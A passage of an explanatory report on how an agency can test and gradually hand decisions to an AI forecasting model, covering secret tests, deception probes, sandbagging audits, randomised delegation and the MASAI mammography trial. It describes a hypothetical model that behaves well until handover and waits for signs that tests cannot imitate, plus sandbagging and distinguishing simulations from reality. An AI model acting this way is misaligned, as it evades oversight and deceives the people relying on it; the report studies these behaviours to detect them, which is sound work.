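Keeping the test secret gives only limited protection against an ignorant forecaster. If she knows how the agency will choose at random among several tests, that choice amounts to a single known test, and Sandroni's theorem applies. Secrecy hurts her when she cannot anticipate the choice, because no single method passes every test. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* gives an example with two yes-or-no questions and tests that pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities at least 3/8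 of the time. An ignorant forecaster who knows which test she faces can guarantee herself almost a 3/8 chance of passing. If she doesn't know, then whatever method she uses, some test passes her at most 1/4 of the time.

Secrecy about which questions count is more useful against an informed model. Suppose the agency asks 1,000 questions and later draws 100 at random for close examination. The model can't behave well only on those 100, because they haven't been chosen when it answers. If it behaved badly on 3% of the 1,000, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

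The sample represents only the questions that the agency could have drawn. To learn how the model behaves when its forecasts settle decisions, the agency has to include some of those decisions in the record. It could let the model's forecasts settle a few randomly chosen, low-risk decisions during the trial, with nothing in the input to show which ones they are. The agency can apply the same idea after the handover through random audits.

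The agency can also test a copy of the model with fake messages announcing that the handover has taken place. Suppose model B mistakes 10% of these tests for the real handover and behaves badly each time. If its mistakes are independent, 29 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. But B might wait for a sign that the agency cannot imitate, such as months of consistent news, and then no number of tests would expose it.

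Evidence from inside the model can distinguish A from B, because two models that give the same forecasts may compute them differently. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, their probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the test data.

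Even at these rates, the probe would raise about ten false alarms for every real one if only one forecast in 1,000 were deceptive. It might also miss model B during the trial, because B's forecasts are honest until the handover and there may be no deceptive activity to detect. Investigators would have to find whatever makes B respond differently after the handover, or trigger it in a simulation.

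Further training can reveal hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The agency could train a copy of its model on past admissions and compare the copy's forecasts with the original's on new questions. A large improvement would show that the original record had understated what the model could do, whether or not it had been holding back.

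## Handing over decisions in stages

No test before a handover can rule out that the model will behave differently afterwards. The tests so far also mainly compare forecasts, while the agency wants good decisions. The agency can reduce both problems by handing over a few decisions at a time and measuring the results.

### From better forecasts to better decisions

A lower Brier score does not help an agency whose threshold lies outside the gap between the two forecasts. Scoring the forecasts by the agency's own losses solves this problem, but only if the agency can calculate the loss from a decision it did not take. It can do so with the simple losses used so far, because the admissions count shows whether extra staff were needed. But if the agency instead measures overtime and the harm to patients from delays, then once it has called in extra staff, it will never learn how many patients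 would have been harmed without them.

It might then judge the model by the weeks when the planners happened to do what the model recommended. This can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all weeks are difficult, and the planners know which ones because they talk to the wards.

| | Loss with extra staff | Loss without |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult week | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Quiet week | 0.2 | 0 |

The planners call in staff only in difficult weeks, so their average loss is 0.2. A model that never recommends calling them in agrees with the planners only in quiet weeks, when the loss is zero, so it looks perfect. If the agency followed it every week, the average loss would be 0.4.

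The decisions the agency hands over may also differ from those in the record. Suppose the model is better by 0.04 in ordinary weeks and worse by 0.06 in surge weeks. If a fifth of the recorded weeks are surge weeks, its average advantage is 0.02. If half of the decisions handed over concern surge weeks, the average becomes −0.01. The agency can correct for this by weighting each type of week by its share of future decisions, but the corrected average is only as reliable as the estimate for surge weeks, which may rest on very few cases.

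### Randomising who decides

When the planners and the model recommend different actions, the agency can toss a coin to decide which recommendation to follow. The weeks when it follows the planners will be as difficult, on average, as the weeks when it follows the model, so the difference in average loss between the two groups estimates the model's advantage when the two recommendations differ.

This takes more data than comparing forecasts, because each week reveals the loss from only one of the two actions. If the agency follows the model in a share q of the disagreements, the number it needs for 80% power is

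n = (2.487 × SD / gap)² / (q(1 − q))

where the SD is that of the loss within each group. With an SD of 0.4 and a gap of 0.1, the agency needs about 396 disagreements if q is one half, and 1,100 if q is one tenth. If it could see both losses every week, and their difference had the same SD, 99 would be enough.

Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one decision rule to estimate how a second rule would have performed. The basic method adapts a weighting formula that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published for surveys in 1952. For each week in which the agency took the action that the second rule would have chosen, the method divides that week's loss by the probability that the agency would take that action. All other weeks count as zero. The average over all weeks estimates the second rule's loss.

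Suppose the agency follows the planners with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. For the model that never recommends a call, a tenth of the difficult weeks provide evidence, and each is weighted by ten, which gives an average of 0.8 for difficult weeks. The average for quiet weeks is still zero, so the estimate for all weeks is 0.4, which is correct.

The agency can use the same data to evaluate a model built after it collected them, but only if every action the model might recommend had some chance of being taken. If the planners always called in staff when they thought a surge was 90% likely, their record contains no data on what happens in such weeks when staff are not called in.

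Old records without deliberate randomisation are riskier still, because the agency has to estimate the probability of each action from the information on file. The result is right only if the file contains everything that influenced both the planners' choice and the loss, which in the example includes what the wards told the planners. "Doubly robust" methods predict the loss from each action and use the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. In large samples, they give the right answer if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, but they cannot correct for what the wards said if it is missing from the file.

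The agency can also monitor randomised decisions continuously. For each disagreement, it records the loss divided by 1 − q if it followed the planners, or the negative of the loss divided by q if it followed the model. The expected value is the model's true advantage on that decision, so the earlier e-process for average performance still works. However, if losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound c rises from 2 to 4 when q is one half and to 20 when q is one tenth. The bets must be much smaller as a result, so the test takes longer.

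### Small gains and rare failures

Suppose the model has made 1,000 decisions without a serious failure, and the lower limit on its advantage is 0.02 units per decision. If conditions stay the same, the agency can expect to gain at least 20 units over the next 1,000 decisions.

Suppose a serious failure would lose 10,000 units. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 decisions without a serious failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000. At that rate, the next 1,000 decisions would bring three failures on average, for an expected loss of 30,000 units, which is 1,500 times the promised gain.

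The 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be zero. An agency that considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand would now expect about one failure in the next 1,000 decisions, or a loss of about 10,000 units. One with good reason to think failures extremely rare would expect a much smaller loss, but its confidence would come from that reason rather than from the record.

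To break even, the model's failure rate must be no more than 0.02/10,000, or two in a million, above the planners' own. If the planners never failed, it would take about 1.5 million clean decisions to establish this from the record alone. The agency can instead limit the loss from each failure. With a failure rate of up to 3 per 1,000 and a gain of 0.02, the handover is worthwhile if no failure can lose more than about 6.7 units. After 1,000 clean decisions, the agency could therefore let the model decide whether to put staff on standby, if a manager can cancel a mistaken decision the next morning with little loss, but it could not yet justify letting the model close a ward.

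A safeguard can reduce the damage from failures, but to make the 10,000-unit failure acceptable at the same failure rate, it would have to prevent the damage in more than 99.9% of cases. The agency would also need evidence that the safeguard is that reliable.

### Four stages

The table shows one possible procedure. The shares are examples, and the agency should set the actual shares, margins and tests before it starts.

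| Stage | Entry test | Random share the planners keep | When the model loses authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent forecasts | The developers have frozen and logged the version | All decisions | It has none yet |
| Advice | Its forecasts would have led to lower losses than the planners' | Half, decided without seeing the advice | Advised decisions turn out worse than unadvised ones |
| Reversible, low-stakes decisions | It is not worse than the advised planners by more than the margin | 20% | An alarm, a serious failure or an untested update |
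| Wider authority | Its actual decisions had lower losses than the planners', and the possible cost of failures is acceptable | 10% | The same events, or the end of a fixed term |

In the silent stage, the agency collects the sealed forecasts described earlier. If it cannot calculate the losses from actions it did not take, it has to randomise some of the planners' decisions even at this stage, or rely on a simpler loss based on the admissions count.

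In the advice stage, the agency randomises when the planners see the model's forecast. Comparing results with and without the forecast shows whether the advice helps, and the advised planners become the baseline for the next stage. If a forecast for one hospital would influence the planners' decisions about others, the agency should randomise whole weeks instead of individual hospitals, although this leaves fewer independent comparisons.

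In the third stage, the model's forecasts begin to affect what happens, so the agency can detect effects that a silent record would miss. The agency should draw the planners' share at random after the model has made its forecast, so that the forecast cannot depend on whether it will count. The agency then widens the model's authority one class of decisions at a time, so good results at large hospitals would not give the model authority over decisions at small ones.

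The planners' share lets the comparison continue and keeps the planners in practice, so they can take over again. But a small share slows detection. In the earlier example, an alarm took up to 85 comparisons, on average, to detect that the model had worsened by 0.10. With ten hospitals and a 10% share, the agency gets one comparison a week, so detection could take 85 weeks.

The agency can shorten the delay by responding in stages. It can monitor the model's loss on every decision the model makes and investigate if the loss rises. It then increases the planners' share of decisions to one half, which provides five comparisons a week and cuts the delay from 85 weeks to 17. If the comparisons show that the model is performing worse than the planners, or if a serious failure occurs, the planners take back all the decisions in that class.

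Taking authority back should require less evidence than granting it. Suppose using the model gains 0.02 per decision if nothing has changed, and loses 0.10 if the model has become worse than the planners. The agency then does better to take the decisions back once it thinks the chance that the model has become worse is above one in six, since 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10) = 1/6. Authority should also lapse after a fixed term unless new results support it. With the limit on drift used earlier, the term would be about eleven weeks.

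### Dividing the permitted error

The procedure has three tests at which the agency could wrongly give the model more authority, and every new version has to take them again. Suppose the agency wants at most a 5% chance of ever making such a mistake. It can divide the 5% among the three tests and then divide each part among successive versions with the fractions used earlier. For version r:

permitted error = share for this stage × 6/(π²r²)

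The agency can allow the most error at the advice stage, where a mistake does the least harm. An e-value must reach 1 divided by the permitted error. The table gives the approximate average length of a betting test at the running example's growth rate of 0.0257 per question.

| Test for | Total permitted error | First version: e-value needed | Questions | Tenth version: e-value needed | Questions |
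|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2.5% | 66 | 160 | 6,580 | 340 |
| Reversible decisions | 1.5% | 110 | 180 | 10,970 | 360 |
| Wider authority | 1% | 164 | 200 | 16,450 | 380 |

The tenth version needs an e-value 100 times as large as the first version's but only about twice as many questions, because the e-value grows exponentially with the number of questions. A single test at the 5% level would take about 117 questions. The old version can keep its authority while a new one is qualifying.

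*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a similar entry test for new medicines. After each trial, a regulator multiplies the new e-value by the earlier ones and approves the medicine if the product reaches a threshold set in advance. Otherwise, the developer chooses whether to pay for another trial or give up. If the regulator approves the medicine, it refunds part of the cost. In simulations based on antibiotic data, this scheme increased the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard fixed-length trials.

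Each of the agency's stages tests a different claim, so the agency has to reset its stake to 1 at each stage and can't multiply e-values across stages, as the regulator can across trials of the same claim. The proposal's standard e-value uses a fixed bet. For a record of 80 successes in 100 cases, tested against a success rate of 70%, it gives only 2.8, compared with 13.1 for the best bet in the running example. The proposal allows other e-values, and the agency would save time by choosing a better one.

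### A partial handover in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a limited handover on more than 100,000 women. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Its score therefore determined whether a second radiologist read a mammogram, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

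If radiologists miss a cancer, nobody knows until it causes symptoms or a later examination reveals it. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The investigators randomly assigned half the women to each group to make the groups comparable.

The trial also checked for early signs of harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and screening without it found 5.1. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), but the analysis was meant to check that detection had not fallen. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

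A later analysis found a clearer benefit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the upper limit for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20.

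| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI group met the non-inferiority criterion, but the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

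The result also depended on some luck. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If there had been 88 in each group, the upper limit would have been about 1.34, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. Interval cancers were so rare that, even with more than 100,000 women, the observed rate in the AI group had to be about 11% lower for the trial to show that the true rate was less than 20% higher.

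Sensitivity improved significantly (p = 0.031). About two thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. Finding more cancers is not always beneficial, because some would never have caused harm. However, the European panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit.

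These results apply to version 1.7 of the software, which the trial used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared it with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but the two versions barely differed on interval cancers. The newer version may well be better, but it would send different women's images to a second radiologist, so a clinic that installed it would no longer be using the system that MASAI tested.

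Other countries are still collecting their own evidence. In November 2026, England announced a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening that is planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Rules for adjusting authority

MASAI tested one fixed division of labour. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting the division continuously. An organisation combines the AI's recommendation with that of an established reference process:

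action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

If the planners would call in 10 extra nurses and the model would call in 20, then with α at 0.3 the agency calls in 13. At each step, the organisation chooses α to maximise its expected long-run benefit minus penalties for risk, for departing from the reference and for the cost of intervening. A further penalty is α times Belief-at-Risk, which is high when the organisation is uncertain about current conditions, when its beliefs have just changed sharply and when the conditions it considers likely would cause large losses.

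In Dixon's simulated investment decisions, the policy limited losses but also reduced gains. When the AI became unreliable, the largest fall in the portfolio's value averaged 12.5%, compared with 34.8% for following the AI alone. When the AI was excellent, the portfolio grew by 6.1% a year, compared with 8.9% with the AI alone and 4.7% with the reference process. The policy beat five simpler ones in three of four conditions, measured by the kind of objective it is designed to maximise. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly moved authority back to the reference process did slightly better.

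Belief-at-Risk multiplies the measure of uncertainty by the other two factors, so it falls to zero when the organisation is certain, even if it is certain of a disaster. The AI's probabilities also help to form the organisation's beliefs, so an AI that overstated the probability of calm conditions could lower Belief-at-Risk and gain authority, although Dixon proves that a change in the AI's stated confidence alone does not affect α. The policy also sets no limit on the chance of trusting a bad model.

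Sun and colleagues provide such a limit for AI analysts that decide whether data support a claim. Let δ be the permitted chance of ever approving a version whose false-positive rate is above a validation level α′. The chance of a false positive in any one decision, when the claim is false, is then at most

α′ + δ(1 − α′)

If the overall target is 5% and δ is 0.5%, α′ has to be 4.52%. Uncertainty about whether the approved version is valid therefore lowers α′ to less than half a percentage point below the overall target.

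The method depends on simulations that take little compute. According to the paper's formula, an update with a false-positive rate one percentage point below α′ has at least a 95% chance of passing if the validator simulates about 24,000 datasets for each of 20 scenarios. The tenth update needs about 41,000 datasets per scenario for the same chance.

The experiments also show why checking only for improvement is dangerous. A rival method approved any update that clearly increased the analyst's power to detect real effects. In the product-launch example, it let through versions with false-positive rates of up to 81.7%, because an analyst that approves nearly everything also detects nearly every real effect. In the same example, the AI proposing updates suggested checking results daily, which raised the false-positive rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the AI devised a valid rule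 that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence.

The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In the drug example, false-positive rates stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of 690 other scenarios and reached 5.8% in the worst. Sun and colleagues also assume that the analyst cannot tell simulated studies from real ones, but a strategic model might be able to.

Policy guidance is less precise. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. One is that agents should earn greater autonomy by demonstrating reliability. Others call for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, and for stop and undo controls that the agent cannot tamper with.

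The companion report explains that people cannot simply approve every action, because users who see many requests begin to accept them without looking (approval fatigue). It cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. For the agency, this supports checking a random sample of decisions carefully instead of asking a planner to confirm all of them.

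The principles do not specify how much autonomy a given level of reliability justifies, so the agency has to set its own tests and margins. The companion report acknowledges that governance lags behind practice, and it excludes agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. The principles also do not resolve the problem of a model that behaves well only until the handover.

### Whether to defer completely

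Once the model has passed these tests, the planners still have to decide what to do when they disagree with it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the view that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of an AI that reliably outperforms them. The main argument for this view is that if the track record shows the AI is right more often, mixing its judgement with your own can only make you less accurate.

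A plain average of the model's and the planners' forecasts can beat the model alone when the model is only slightly better than the planners, as an earlier example showed. A better record therefore supports complete deference to the model only when its advantage is large relative to the disagreement between the forecasts, and even then a more selective way of combining them might do better.

Lange objects to complete deference on other grounds. An AI's output may not take into account everything its users know, yet its success can lead them to assume that it does. The output may also come without reasons, so a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis abandons her own reasoning and gets nothing to replace it. Lange argues that people should treat the AI's output as one reason among others. This would also help them keep their skills and give them grounds for continued oversight.

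In practice, Lange's position is closer to deference than this suggests. People should defer by default to an AI with an established advantage, and withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

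The agency can check the first three against its records. The fourth is harder to check, because planners who dislike a forecast may convince themselves that they have information the model lacks. A planner has good reason to override the model after just hearing that a neighbouring hospital is closing its emergency department, but not merely because the forecast is surprising.

The agency can test this judgement too. It asks the planners to record each proposed override and the reason for it, then carries out a random half of the low-stakes ones. If overrides based on news from the wards reduce losses and those based on general unease do not, the planners should keep only the right to make the first kind. With an SD of 0.4, detecting an average benefit of 0.1 from either kind would again take about 396 proposed overrides of that kind.
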